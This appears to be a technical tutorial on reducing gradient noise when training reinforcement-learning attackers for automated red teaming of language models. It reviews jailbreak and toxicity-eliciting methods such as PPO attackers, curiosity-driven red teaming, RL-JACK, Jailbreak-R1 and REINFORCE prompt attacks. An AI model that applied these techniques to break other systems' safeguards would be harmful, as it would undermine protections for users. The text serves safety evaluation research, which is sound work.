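# Variance reduction for score-function gradients in automated red teaming

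## Why gradients from sampled attacks are noisy, and how a baseline helps

Automated red teaming uses software to search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave, such as by giving a harmful answer it was trained to refuse, leaking a password, or obeying an instruction that a stranger hid in a web page. The name comes from military and security exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. People also red team by hand, but they write test prompts slowly and tend to reuse tricks they know, while a program can try many thousands of inputs and keep what works. AI developers run these searches before they release a model, and outside evaluators, academic researchers and companies with customer-facing chatbots run them too. They want to know how often the system fails and to collect examples of the failures, which developers can use to train the system or to build a filter that catches them.

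An attacker typically produces a test input, called an attack, and sends it to the target, which is the model or guarded system under test. Each call to the target is one query. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, reads the target's reply and gives the attack a reward, often 1 if the target misbehaved and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that receive a reward of 1.

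Many attackers are themselves language models, and reinforcement learning can train them: the attacker writes attacks, collects rewards, and adjusts its weights so that well-rewarded attacks become more likely. In the vocabulary of that field the attacker is a policy, a probability distribution π(x) over texts x that depends on a long list of parameters θ. Training tries to maximise the expected reward

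J(θ) = E[r(x)] = Σ π(x) r(x),

where the sum runs over all texts the attacker could write. With rewards of 0 and 1, J is the success rate the attacker would reach over endlessly many attempts.

### From a success rate to a gradient

Increasing J step by step requires its gradient ∇J, the list of its derivatives with respect to every parameter. In red teaming, one usually can't compute this gradient with the chain rule, which would require differentiating the judge's verdict with respect to the reply, the reply with respect to the attack, and the attack with respect to θ. Attacks and replies consist of tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary and can't be changed by an infinitesimal amount. The target often sits behind a commercial interface that returns text but no derivatives. A judge that returns only 1 or 0 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Someone with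 the target's weights can get around some of these obstacles, but an evaluator testing another company's product doesn't have that access.

The score-function gradient needs none of those derivatives. The reward of a fixed text does not depend on θ, so the derivative falls on the probabilities alone:

∇J = Σ r(x) ∇π(x).

Sampling cannot estimate this sum directly, because its terms do not carry the weights π(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by π(x), and using the rule that ∇π(x)/π(x) equals ∇log π(x), turns the sum into an average over the attacker's own samples:

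∇J = Σ π(x) r(x) ∇log π(x) = E[r(x) s(x)], with s(x) = ∇log π(x).

Statisticians call s(x) the score. It is the direction in parameter space that makes the text x more probable, and is unrelated to the judge's mark. To estimate the gradient, we draw N attacks, query the target with each, multiply each attack's score by its reward, and average the results. The reward enters only as a number, so the target and the judge can be black boxes. The score takes little computation. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a language model's probability for a text is a product of next-token probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and ordinary backpropagation through the attacker gives the gradient of that sum.

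*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces the score-function identity to several groups in the 1960s, including Miller, who used it to design stable nuclear reactors, and Rubinstein, who used it in early Monte Carlo optimisation. Glynn, and Reiman and Weiss, derived it again in the late 1980s for queueing systems and named it the likelihood-ratio method. Ronald Williams brought the same estimator into reinforcement learning in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

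The score-function gradient estimate is noisy partly because it depends on the absolute size of the reward. If a judge marks replies from 0 to 10 and every attack in a batch earns 9 or 10, the estimate strongly pushes up the probability of every sampled attack, although only the one-point difference helps distinguish better attacks from worse ones. Mohamed and colleagues plot an extreme case in which the cost is always 100. The true gradient is zero because changing the parameters cannot change the cost, yet the estimates still scatter around zero. Longer attacks add noise. Given the tokens before it, each token's contribution to the score averages zero, so the contributions are uncorrelated and their expected squared lengths add up. A long attack therefore tends to have a large score, and a single reward at the end does not show which of its tokens mattered.

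Drawing more attacks always reduces the noise, but the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/N while the number of queries grows in proportion to N, so halving the typical error takes four times as many queries. Less noisy estimators exist, but red-teamers can't meet their requirements. The pathwise estimator needs a differentiable reward. The measure-valued estimator, which had the lowest variance in several of Mohamed and colleagues' toy problems, needs two evaluations of the reward for every parameter. For an attacker with a billion parameters, a single estimate would take two billion queries, while the score-function estimator can use just one.

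### Subtracting a baseline

The remedy for the batch of nines and tens is to subtract about 9.5 from every reward. Attacks that score above that number then become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. The number subtracted is the baseline b, and the difference r(x) − b is the advantage.

Subtracting b leaves the average of the estimator unchanged. The extra term has expectation

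E[b s(x)] = b Σ π(x) ∇π(x)/π(x) = b Σ ∇π(x) = b ∇(Σ π(x)) = b ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever θ is. Another way to see it is that the score has mean zero, which makes E[r s] the covariance between reward and score, and adding a constant to one variable never changes a covariance.

The proof pulls b out of the sum, which is valid only if b does not depend on the attack it is applied to. It may depend on anything fixed beforehand, such as the task the attacker received or the earlier turns of a conversation. A critic, a learned model that predicts the expected reward for each task, satisfies this condition. So does the leave-one-out baseline, the mean reward of the other attacks sampled for the same task. Using an attack's own reward r(x) as its baseline violates the condition and would make every advantage, and therefore every gradient, zero. A batch average that includes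 the attack's own reward causes the same error to a lesser degree.

Unbiasedness does not determine which b to choose, and for some years researchers relied on intuition alone. Richard Sutton proposed the average reward in 1984. Williams proved that baselines add no bias, but *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013; first appeared in 2001) reports that he found "no basis for choosing" among them. However, Peter Dayan had worked out the best choice in 1990 for problems with two possible actions.

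### The constant baseline with the least variance

The general answer takes a few lines. The gradient is a vector, so one first has to settle what its variance is. The usual definition adds up the variances of the components, and for one sampled attack it gives

V(b) = E[(r − b)² ‖s‖²] − ‖∇J‖²,

where ‖s‖² is the squared length of the score. The last term does not contain b. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives −2E[r‖s‖²] + 2b E[‖s‖²] = 0, so the best constant baseline is

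b_opt = E[r‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²].

With a single parameter, this is E[r s²]/E[s²], the average reward with each attack weighted by the squared length of its score. As *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes, it equals the plain average reward when the reward is uncorrelated with that squared length.

Completing the square shows what a wrong choice costs:

V(b) = V(b_opt) + (b − b_opt)² E[‖s‖²].

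Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result of this form for baselines that vary with the state of the environment: the variance is the optimal variance plus a weighted squared distance from the optimal baseline. Using no baseline is the same as setting b = 0, so a baseline reduces variance exactly when it is closer to b_opt than zero is. With positive rewards, that means between 0 and twice b_opt. Outside that range, the baseline increases the variance. This is why Mohamed and colleagues warn that the common running average of past rewards is not guaranteed to reduce variance.

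Most practitioners use the average reward as the baseline, which theory only partly justifies. Weaver and Tao proved that the average is the best constant baseline for tasks with a long stream of rewards, in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. In their three-state test problem, the best baseline rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to almost exactly the average at 0.99. Their proof does not cover an attacker that writes one text and receives one reward.

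*Collective is different* (2025), a study of self-organised patterning that uses the same gradient estimator, estimates b_opt by replacing both expectations with sample averages. The result converges to b_opt as the sample grows. For a large language model, computing ‖s‖² is computationally demanding because it requires a separate gradient for every attack, while training software normally computes only the gradient of the whole batch.

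### Control variates in general

A baseline is one case of a general device from simulation, the control variate. Suppose one wants the mean of a noisy quantity f and can also observe a related quantity h whose mean is known. On each sample, h departs from its mean by a visible amount, and one can correct f for it:

f_new = f − β(h − E[h]).

The correction has mean zero, so f_new has the same mean as f for any fixed β. Its variance is Var(f) − 2β Cov(f, h) + β² Var(h), which is smallest at

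β = Cov(f, h) / Var(h).

At that value, the fraction of the original variance that remains is 1 minus the squared correlation between f and h. Because the correlation is squared, it must be high to remove most of the variance. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the variance, and one of 0.9 leaves 19%. Variance also falls as 1/N, so reducing it to 19% is worth about as much as making five times as many queries. A red-teamer should compare these two options before building anything elaborate.

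The baseline is the case where f is r s and h is the score s, whose mean is zero. With one parameter, the best coefficient is Cov(r s, s)/Var(s) = E[r s²]/E[s²], the formula above. In the longer journal version of their paper, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) treat both baselines and actor-critic methods, which train a critic alongside the policy, as additive control variates.

Other functions can serve as h, such as the verdict of a judge that takes less compute to run, as long as the mean of the correction is easy to compute. A popular method in statistics builds h from a Taylor expansion of the reward, but it fails here for the same reason the chain rule does. Estimating β from the same samples that go into the gradient biases the gradient estimate, because the coefficient then depends on the noise it is meant to correct. Mohamed and colleagues say this bias is often small and shrinks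 quickly as the number of samples grows.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

How much a baseline reduces the noise depends on how often attacks succeed. Let the reward r be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and assume for now that the score s has the same mean squared norm for successful and failed attacks. With a baseline b, the second moment of the estimator, E[(r − b)²‖s‖²], then factors into E[(r − b)²] times E[‖s‖²], and only the first factor depends on the baseline. That factor is E[r²] = p without a baseline, and p(1 − p), the variance of the reward, when the baseline is the success rate p. The baseline therefore reduces the second moment by a fraction p, which is 50% when half the attacks succeed, 90% when p is 0.9, and 1% when p is 0.01.

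A baseline helps least when attacks rarely succeed, which is when a red-teamer most needs help. If 1% of attacks succeed and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then without a baseline, failures contribute nothing to the gradient estimate. Subtracting a baseline of 0.01 gives each success a weight of 0.99 and each failure a weight of −0.01, so failures slightly lower the probability of their text. This barely reduces the noise, because nearly all of it comes from whether a rare success happens to fall into the batch, and 37% of batches of 100 attacks contain none.

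The noise also grows relative to the gradient as p falls. Since only successes contribute to E[r s], the gradient equals p times the average score of a successful attack. If that average stays about the same as p changes, the second moment divided by the squared gradient scales as 1/p without a baseline and as (1 − p)/p with one. At p = 0.01 these factors are 100 and 99, so an attacker with a 1% success rate needs roughly a hundred times as many samples to reach a given relative accuracy as an attacker that almost always succeeds would need without a baseline.

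The assumption about score sizes matters, and the smallest possible policy shows how much. Let the attacker choose between two fixed attacks, one that always works and one that always fails. It picks the working one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where the single parameter θ is the logit. The expected reward is p and its derivative is p(1 − p). The score is 1 − p for the working attack and −p for the failing one, so the less likely choice always has the larger score. With baseline b, the estimate is (1 − b)(1 − p) after a success and bp after a failure. Its variance is p(1 − p)(1 − p − b)², and dividing by the squared derivative gives the relative variance

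(1 − p − b)² / (p(1 − p)).

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) obtain the same expression for the variance of the natural gradient, which rescales the update so that its mean in this problem is exactly 1.

| Success probability p | Second moment left by baseline p, equal score sizes | Two attacks: relative variance, no baseline | Two attacks: relative variance, baseline p | Two attacks: relative variance, baseline 1 − p |
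|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 99 | 97 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.11 | 7.1 | 0 |

At a 1% success rate, using the average reward as a baseline again barely reduces the variance. At 90%, it makes the variance 64 times what it would be with no baseline. Dayan's 1990 result, applied to these rewards, gives 1 − p as the best baseline, where p is the success rate. At p = 0.9 the best baseline is 0.1 and only baselines between 0 and 0.2 reduce the variance, so the average reward of 0.9 is far too high. The average reward reduces the variance only when p is below two thirds.

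With b = 1 − p the variance is zero, because a success and a failure produce the same update, p(1 − p), which is the true derivative. This happens only because there are two options, so if one attack fails, the other must work. When there are billions of possible texts, one failure doesn't indicate what to try next. The dependence between score size and reward does carry over, however. Once an attacker succeeds most of the time, its failures tend to be improbable texts with large scores, which pull b_opt, the baseline that minimizes variance, below the average reward.

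### Is the optimal baseline worth computing?

Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, studied this gap between the best baseline and the value function, the usual baseline in reinforcement learning. The value function is the expected reward given the current state, which for an attacker means the expected reward given the task. They derived the baseline that minimises the second moment of the gradient when the baseline may depend on the state and on everything before it. For a batch of one and a single action, it is the formula for b_opt with both expectations conditioned on the state. For larger batches, it also uses correlations between samples from the same episode. They then proved that the value function is optimal if the batch holds one sample and the squared length of the score is the same for every action available in the state. They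 expect this condition hardly ever to hold exactly, though the two baselines should be close when the squared lengths are nearly equal.

Their proof that the gap can be arbitrarily large uses a small game. A gambler flips a coin twice and earns $1 for two tails, $2 for two heads and $4 for one of each, and the policy chooses the coin's bias. The optimal baseline reduces the variance to zero, while the value function leaves some, and multiplying all the payoffs by a large enough constant makes that remaining variance arbitrarily large. This also enlarges the true gradient, so the relative noise with the value-function baseline doesn't change. Still, the game shows that a value function can leave noise that another unbiased baseline would remove completely.

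In practice, the gain from the optimal baseline nearly disappeared. Keane and Gao added a learned optimal baseline to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and trained it 50 times on each of two simulated control tasks, a walking robot and a lunar lander. On the walker, neither the reward curves nor the gradient variance differed meaningfully from ordinary PPO. On the lander, the variance was again nearly the same, and ordinary PPO learned slightly faster. They also froze 12 policies per task and fitted each baseline on 100,000 steps. With plain REINFORCE, the value function then gave significantly lower variance than the learned optimal baseline. The formula is optimal only if one knows the expectations in it, and a ratio of two gradient-weighted averages is harder for a network to learn than an average reward.

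These were control problems with small networks, and an attacker that writes text might behave differently. But the extra per-sample gradients take more compute for a language model, and nothing suggests that the ratio would be easier to learn. The average reward for the task seems a good default because it is convenient and the loss from using it is usually modest, but it is less trustworthy when the attacker's success rate is very high.

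### Why less variance need not mean more successful attacks

Some methods reduce noise further by accepting a systematic error. Let g be an estimate of the true gradient ∇J. Its bias is E[g] − ∇J, the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many estimates. Its variance is E[‖g − E[g]‖²], the scatter around its own average. Its mean squared error is E[‖g − ∇J‖²], which equals the squared length of the bias plus the variance. More samples shrink the variance but not this kind of bias, so a biased estimator can have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one when queries are few and a higher one when they are many. Whether an estimator is biased depends on the stated objective. For example, group normalisation, which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, changes how much each task counts, so it can give a biased estimate of the gradient of the average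 success rate.

Mean squared error can also mislead. Halving every estimate cuts the variance to a quarter and introduces a bias, but with plain gradient ascent it affects training exactly as halving the step size would. This rescaling does not change the variance relative to the squared gradient. That relative variance also appears in the standard guarantee for a single update, which Chung and colleagues quote from optimisation theory. For an objective with bounded curvature, the guaranteed improvement at the best step size is proportional to 1/(1 + relative variance). In the two-attack example at p = 0.01, moving from no baseline to baseline p raises this factor from 1/100 to 1/98, a gain of 2%. At p = 0.5, the same change doubles it.

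There is direct evidence that baselines help when the policy is a language model. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, added a baseline to a method that steers a model's text towards a specified distribution of topics, sentiment or gender. With the baseline, the model met the specification more closely, and training was more stable with small batches and needed fewer samples. Their objective was not a success rate, but its gradient has the same form and noise.

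The guarantee covers only one step, however, and each step changes which attacks the attacker samples next. Chung and colleagues isolated this effect using a policy with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared baselines half a point above and half a point below b_opt, which give identical variance because the baseline affects variance only through its squared distance from b_opt. Under natural-gradient updates, all 15 plotted runs with the high baseline reached the best action, while some runs with the low one settled permanently on the action worth 0.7. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so whatever the policy samples becomes more likely, and it soon samples little else. They also prove that in such a three-action problem, the minimum-variance baseline itself can make the policy converge permanently on an inferior action, with positive probability, while a noisier baseline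 set between the best and second-best rewards reaches the best action with certainty.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the variance of the natural policy gradient is unbounded with or without a value-function baseline, so lower variance cannot explain why the baseline works. In this setting, the baseline's main effect is to make the updates less aggressive, and the paper proves that this is enough for convergence to the best policy.

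Both results concern natural gradients in small problems. For the ordinary gradient, Chung and colleagues prove eventual convergence in the two-action case, although in their experiments a negative baseline could still leave the policy stuck near the wrong action for a long time. An attacker in red teaming could get stuck in a similar way. It might find a phrasing that works on three attempts in ten, reinforce it at every success, and stop producing a different phrasing that would have worked on eight in ten. By then its gradient estimates may be quite precise, because it samples almost the same text every time. Greater precision also doesn't correct a flawed judge. If the judge wrongly labels some harmless replies as failures of the target, a more precise gradient trains the attacker to elicit those replies sooner.

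To fix this, Chung and colleagues propose to keep sampling every action with sufficient probability and correct for it by reweighting, which guarantees convergence for any bounded baseline. This is feasible with three actions, but an attacker choosing among all possible texts cannot give each one an appreciable share of its queries, so it has to get variety some other way.

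## Attackers with a learned baseline: red teaming with PPO

Early attackers trained by reinforcement learning used a critic as their baseline. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) built one of the first in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and the attacker also started from Gopher. The attacker wrote opening questions, and a smaller classifier estimated the probability q that the chatbot's reply was offensive. The reward was −log(1 − q), which rises steeply as q approaches 1, from 0.69 at q = 0.5 to 4.6 at q = 0.99.

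Before any training, 3.7% of half a million sampled questions drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on those questions, then trained it further with advantage actor-critic (A2C). They also penalised the attacker for drifting from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence between the two probability distributions. With the weakest penalty they tried, over 40% of the questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the same word. With the strongest, the questions were about as effective and varied as those written by paid human adversaries.

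### A critic for half-written attacks

In A2C the actor is the attacker, and the critic is either a second network or an extra output on the attacker's network. Let s_t be the task plus the attack tokens written before token t. The critic's prediction V(s_t) is an estimate of the average reward if the attacker samples the rest of the attack from its current policy. For example, the prediction might rise from 0.2 to 0.3 after a promising opening and fall again after a clumsy continuation.

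Because the score of an attack is a sum over its tokens, each token can have its own baseline. If the finished attack earns R, the gradient estimate is

Σ (R − V(s_t)) ∇log π(x_t | s_t),

where the sum runs over the tokens x_t. This estimate is unbiased even if the critic is badly wrong, since V(s_t) depends only on text that came before the token it applies to.

The critic is trained to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards of finished attacks. This takes extra compute and memory but no extra queries. Each query provides one training example per prefix of the attack, so a ten-token attack provides ten. These examples all share one outcome, so they are much less informative than ten separate queries.

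### Generalised advantage estimation

A good critic also offers a less noisy way to judge a token, which is to look at how much the prediction changes when the attacker adds it. With a reward only at the end and no discounting, this change is

δ_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

for every token but the last. For the last token, the actual reward replaces the next prediction, so δ_T = R − V(s_T). Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these changes, giving less weight to later ones:

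A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + … + λ^{T−t}δ_T.

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, A_t includes only the token's own change. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and A_t becomes R − V(s_t), the unbiased form above. When λ is below 1, the estimate also includes V(s_{t+1}). That prediction depends on the token being evaluated, so it is not a valid baseline, and the critic's errors in it bias the gradient.

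In an example attack of two tokens, the critic correctly predicts a success probability of 0.2 before the first token but wrongly predicts 0.3 after it. Attacks that begin with this token succeed half the time, so its true advantage is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The estimated advantage is 0.1 + λ(R − 0.3), which has mean 0.1 + 0.2λ and variance 0.25λ². The last three columns give the mean squared error after averaging the estimate over 1, 100 or 1,000 attacks that share this first token.

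| λ | Bias | Variance, one attack | Error, 1 attack | Error, 100 attacks | Error, 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.0400 | 0.04000 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.0106 | 0.01006 |
| 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.0024 | 0.00033 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |

With one attack, relying entirely on the critic works best. With 100, λ = 0.95 is slightly better than the unbiased λ = 1, but above about 240 attacks λ = 1 is better. A real batch contains few attacks with the same opening, which is a reason to set λ below 1. However, the critic's errors tend to be largest early in training, when it has been trained on few outcomes.

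### What clipping adds

A2C uses each batch of attacks for one update and then throws it away. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes several updates from the same batch, which saves queries but creates a problem, because after the first update the attacker is no longer the one that wrote the attacks. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current attacker and its probability when the attack was sampled. For each token it maximises

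min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where A is the advantage and "clip" holds ρ within the stated limits.

At the first update, ρ is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary advantage-weighted gradient. Later, with ε = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.10 stops contributing once its probability rises above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. This limits how far one lucky success can move the attacker over repeated updates.

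Clipping limits how far the attacker's policy moves in response to the advantages, but it doesn't reduce the noise in them. It also adds bias, because it discards part of the gradient. The limit is relative to a token's current probability, so a token with probability 0.5 can move to about 0.6 on one batch, while a token with probability 0.001 can only move to about 0.0012. An attacker that finds a rare phrasing that works therefore usually has to find it several more times before the phrasing becomes common.

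### Curiosity-driven red teaming

*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known PPO attacker of this period, which was trained to avoid the kind of repetition that Perez and colleagues had seen. The attacker was a small GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. In one task, it added up to ten tokens to the first four words of a film review, and a GPT-2 model tuned on film reviews continued the text. In the other, it was given three sample instructions and wrote a new one of up to 20 tokens for an instruction-following model, either another GPT-2 or the seven-billion-parameter Dolly. The main reward was a hate-speech classifier's estimate of the probability that the target model's output was toxic. Each method tested generated 100,000 test cases in the film-review task and 40,000 in the instruction task.

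Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.95, close to the unbiased value of 1, but the critic still strongly affects the updates for early tokens, which set the direction of the attack. For the first token of a ten-token attack, the final reward has a weight of 0.95⁹, or 0.63, and the critic's later predictions have the remaining 0.37. In a 20-token attack, the reward's weight drops to 0.38, so the first token's update depends mostly on the critic.

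No choice of λ prevents collapse, because maximising expected reward gives the attacker no incentive to find a second successful attack once it has one. The critic may even reinforce the collapse. If the attacker keeps repeating a text that scores 0.95, an accurate critic will predict 0.95, the advantages will shrink to almost nothing, and the updates will no longer push the attacker towards other texts.

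To remedy this, Hong and colleagues added to the reward a bonus for randomness in the attacker's choices (an entropy bonus) and two novelty rewards, which fall when a new attack shares word sequences with earlier attacks or resembles them in meaning. The novelty rewards compare each attack with everything the attacker has written during training, so the reward for the same text falls as the history grows. This probably makes the reward harder for the critic to predict, because predictions learned from older batches come out too high. Hong and colleagues didn't measure that effect.

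On film reviews, the curious attacker drew about as many toxic replies as plain PPO, with much more varied attacks. Against both instruction-following targets, its attacks were more varied and also drew more toxic replies. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the attacker's word choices more random, increased variety far less, and no setting of the KL penalty matched the curious attacker on both success and variety. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety of meaning but not of wording.

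Collapse is clearest with two other targets, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, for which each method generated 120,000 test cases. The curious attacker found about 50,000 distinct attacks that the classifier scored above 0.9. Plain PPO, run four times against GPT-3.5 with different random seeds, found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395. These counts are low because in two of the runs the attacker found something that worked and repeated it, while in the other two it stayed varied but never found successful attacks. A less noisy gradient might have helped the latter two runs, but it would not have helped the two that collapsed.

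The success counts should be treated with caution because the attacker learned to elicit replies that a classifier would rate as toxic. Hong and colleagues found 196 successful prompts against Llama 2, which gave no toxic replies in its developer's own test. But one of their published examples is a polite reply explaining that cats cannot be friends with humans, which the classifier rated 99% likely to be toxic. In a pilot study, 16 people wrote 100 prompts for the same model, and none scored above 0.5. People may be worse at finding successful prompts, or they may have been looking for toxic replies rather than the classifier's mistakes.

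Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 3,000 of Dolly's replies for each method. According to their table of agreement, GPT-4 considered 47% of the classifier's flagged replies harmless. They report a precision of 0.71 for the classifier, which would make that share 29%, but this doesn't match the table.

All the reinforcement-learning methods in the study used PPO with a critic, so the comparison provides a lot of evidence about novelty rewards but cannot show what the critic contributed.

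### Later experiments with PPO attackers

*RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built to compare such attackers, does not fill that gap. Its code has GAE as a separate module, but its ablations do not remove the critic or vary λ. The paper reimplemented five methods on the same PPO code, including plain PPO and curiosity-driven red teaming. The attacker and targets were all GPT-2 models, and each run used 50,000 queries and took up to an hour on one desktop graphics card. The experiments varied the novelty reward, the batch size, the KL penalty, the use of low-rank adaptation (which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model), and the rule for adjusting the weight on a constraint against gibberish.

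Two results from Zheng and colleagues still bear on gradient noise. Batches of 256 attacks gave better results than batches of 64 in most experiments, which they attribute to lower variance in the gradient estimates. The larger batches needed no extra queries, since the total was fixed, but the attacker collected fresh attacks only about 195 times instead of 780. They also found that a novelty reward given after every token did about as well as one given at the end of the attack. Attackers trained with the per-token reward found toxic replies faster than those trained with one of the end-of-attack methods, but with less variety. Per-token rewards give a per-token critic more to learn from, so this experiment would have been a good place to test one.

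The most recent study, *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, May 2026), comes closer to testing the critic but uses a very different attacker. A small trained network picks one of five ways to rewrite a prompt, such as shortening or rephrasing it, and a helper language model does the rewriting. Each step is one complete rewrite, and a sequence lasts between 5 and 50 steps.

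They compared PPO with a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which has no policy gradient. It learns to predict the future reward of each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The two performed about equally well against four open-weight targets with one to four billion parameters, so predicting reward seems to be enough to choose among five rewriting operations. This is weak evidence about an attacker like Hong and colleagues' GPT-2, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step and would need a useful prediction for each.

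For PPO, Mohammedalamen and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.8 to 0.99 against one target and settled on 0.95, but they tried neither λ = 1 nor PPO without a critic. The form of the reward made a clearer difference than the choice of algorithm. They counted an attack as successful if the reply was similar enough to a reference answer and contained no refusal phrase. Against the Qwen3 target, a sparse reward for meeting both conditions gave a 63% success rate, while a graded reward for similarity alone gave 46%. The graded reward did better on the smallest Llama model, which refused more often (37% to 32%), and whenever a safety filter guarded the target. They suggest that sparse rewards give PPO too little to learn from when successes are rare.

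### The case for dropping the critic

Some researchers had by then abandoned the critic. In *RL-JACK*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker that chooses among ten prompt-writing strategies. They removed the critic from PPO because it takes compute to train and because, they argued, its prediction errors would bias the training. The first reason is correct, but the second does not apply to the advantage they wrote down, which is the full return minus the critic's prediction. With this advantage (the λ = 1 case), a poor critic can add variance but not bias.

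Chen and colleagues also did not replace the critic with another baseline. Their reward was the similarity between the target's reply and a reference answer, and by their account a refusal received about 0.6. Suppose half the attempts receive a reward of 0.6 and half receive 0.8. The mean squared reward is then 0.5, while the mean squared distance from the average of 0.7 is only 0.01. If the score function is equally large for good and bad attempts, subtracting 0.7 from the reward would cut the second moment of the gradient estimate fiftyfold. RL-JACK still outperformed five other attacks on most measures, probably because choosing among ten strategies is a fairly easy learning problem. Chen and colleagues report no run with the critic left in.

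A year later, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) made a fuller argument against PPO in *Jailbreak-R1*. They argued that it learns too little from sparse rewards and can't estimate advantages accurately when diversity is a property of the whole attack rather than of single tokens. They trained a seven-billion-parameter attacker, replacing the critic with group normalisation, which compares each attack with others written for the same task.

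Changing the baseline does not solve the problem of sparse rewards. Guo and colleagues sampled six attacks per task. At a 1% success rate, all six fail 94% of the time, so every reward is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the gradient. In their ablation, rewards did not rise steadily when they trained against the original target, even with group normalisation. Rewards rose once they started with deliberately weakened copies of the target and moved on to stronger ones. The easier targets made the rewards less sparse, and a PPO attacker could have used them too.

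A diversity reward for the whole attack still has an expected value given the first few tokens, and a critic estimates that value. But the critic has to learn it from one noisy number per attack, and that number also depends on the attacker's other outputs. Guo and colleagues are therefore reasonable to worry about how well a critic would learn, but they do not prove that it would fail. Jailbreak-R1 reached an average success rate of 65% across eight targets, against 52% for the best earlier method they tested. However, the methods compared used different attackers and training data, and the main ablations do not include the same attacker trained with a critic.

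How much could a critic add in the best case? Let σ² be the variance of the final reward for a given task. If all tokens share one baseline for the task, each token's advantage has variance σ². An accurate per-token critic with λ = 1 removes whatever the earlier tokens have already settled. If each of T tokens settles an equal share of the outcome, the remaining variance falls from σ² at the first token to σ²/T at the last, and averages

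σ² (T + 1) / (2T).

This is 0.55σ² for ten tokens and 0.525σ² for 20. A perfect critic would then reduce the noise in the gradient roughly as much as using a little less than twice as many queries. The gain is smaller when the target's replies vary from one call to the next, because no critic can predict that variation from the attack. If that variation accounts for half of σ², the variance left for a ten-token attack is 0.775σ². A critic also helps more when the opening words decide the outcome, and doesn't help at all when the outcome depends entirely on the last word.

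Lowering λ could remove much more variance. With λ = 0 and a perfect critic, the advantage estimate for each of the ten tokens would include only that token's own tenth of σ². But the critic would have to estimate each token's contribution accurately, and it learns from the same few successes as the attacker.

For short attacks with one reward at the end, a per-token critic helps modestly at best. Dropping it makes sense for a seven-billion-parameter attacker, because a separate critic of the same size could roughly double the memory needed for training. With a 137-million-parameter attacker, the memory saving is trivial, and an evaluator who pays for every query has little reason to give up a baseline that needs no extra queries. A critic is more useful in long conversations, where an early turn can largely determine the outcome and the target's replies show how the attack is going.

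## REINFORCE attacks on prompts: a baseline from a few samples

The leave-one-out baseline needs only several samples for the same task, not a trained critic. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) uses it in an attack that trains no attacker model. Instead, a search procedure edits a single prompt until the target complies with a harmful request.

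### The target's own replies as samples

In the PPO attacks, the attacker writes the sampled texts and the gradient changes the attacker's weights. Here the samples are the target's replies to the current prompt, and the gradient changes the prompt. If P(y | x) is the probability that the target answers prompt x with reply y, and r(y) is the judge's score for that reply, the objective is

J(x) = E[r(y)] = Σ P(y | x) r(y),

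where the sum runs over all possible replies. With a well-calibrated judge, J is the probability of a harmful reply. The score-function derivation carries over, with the target in the attacker's place:

∇J = E[r(y) s(y)], with s(y) = ∇log P(y | x).

The derivatives are now with respect to the prompt. The derivation requires that a reply's reward stay the same when the prompt changes, so Geisler and colleagues give the judge the original request instead of the edited prompt.

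The attack requires the target's weights, because computing s(y) means backpropagating through the target's network from the reply to the prompt. The judge can still be a black box. A developer can test its own model this way, and anyone can test a model with published weights, but an evaluator with only a chat interface cannot.

A prompt consists of discrete tokens, so the search cannot simply follow the gradient. Geisler and colleagues added their objective to two existing attacks that handle this problem differently. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to propose several hundred one-token changes, scores each changed prompt, and keeps the best. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) adjusts a continuous version of the prompt and rounds it back to tokens.

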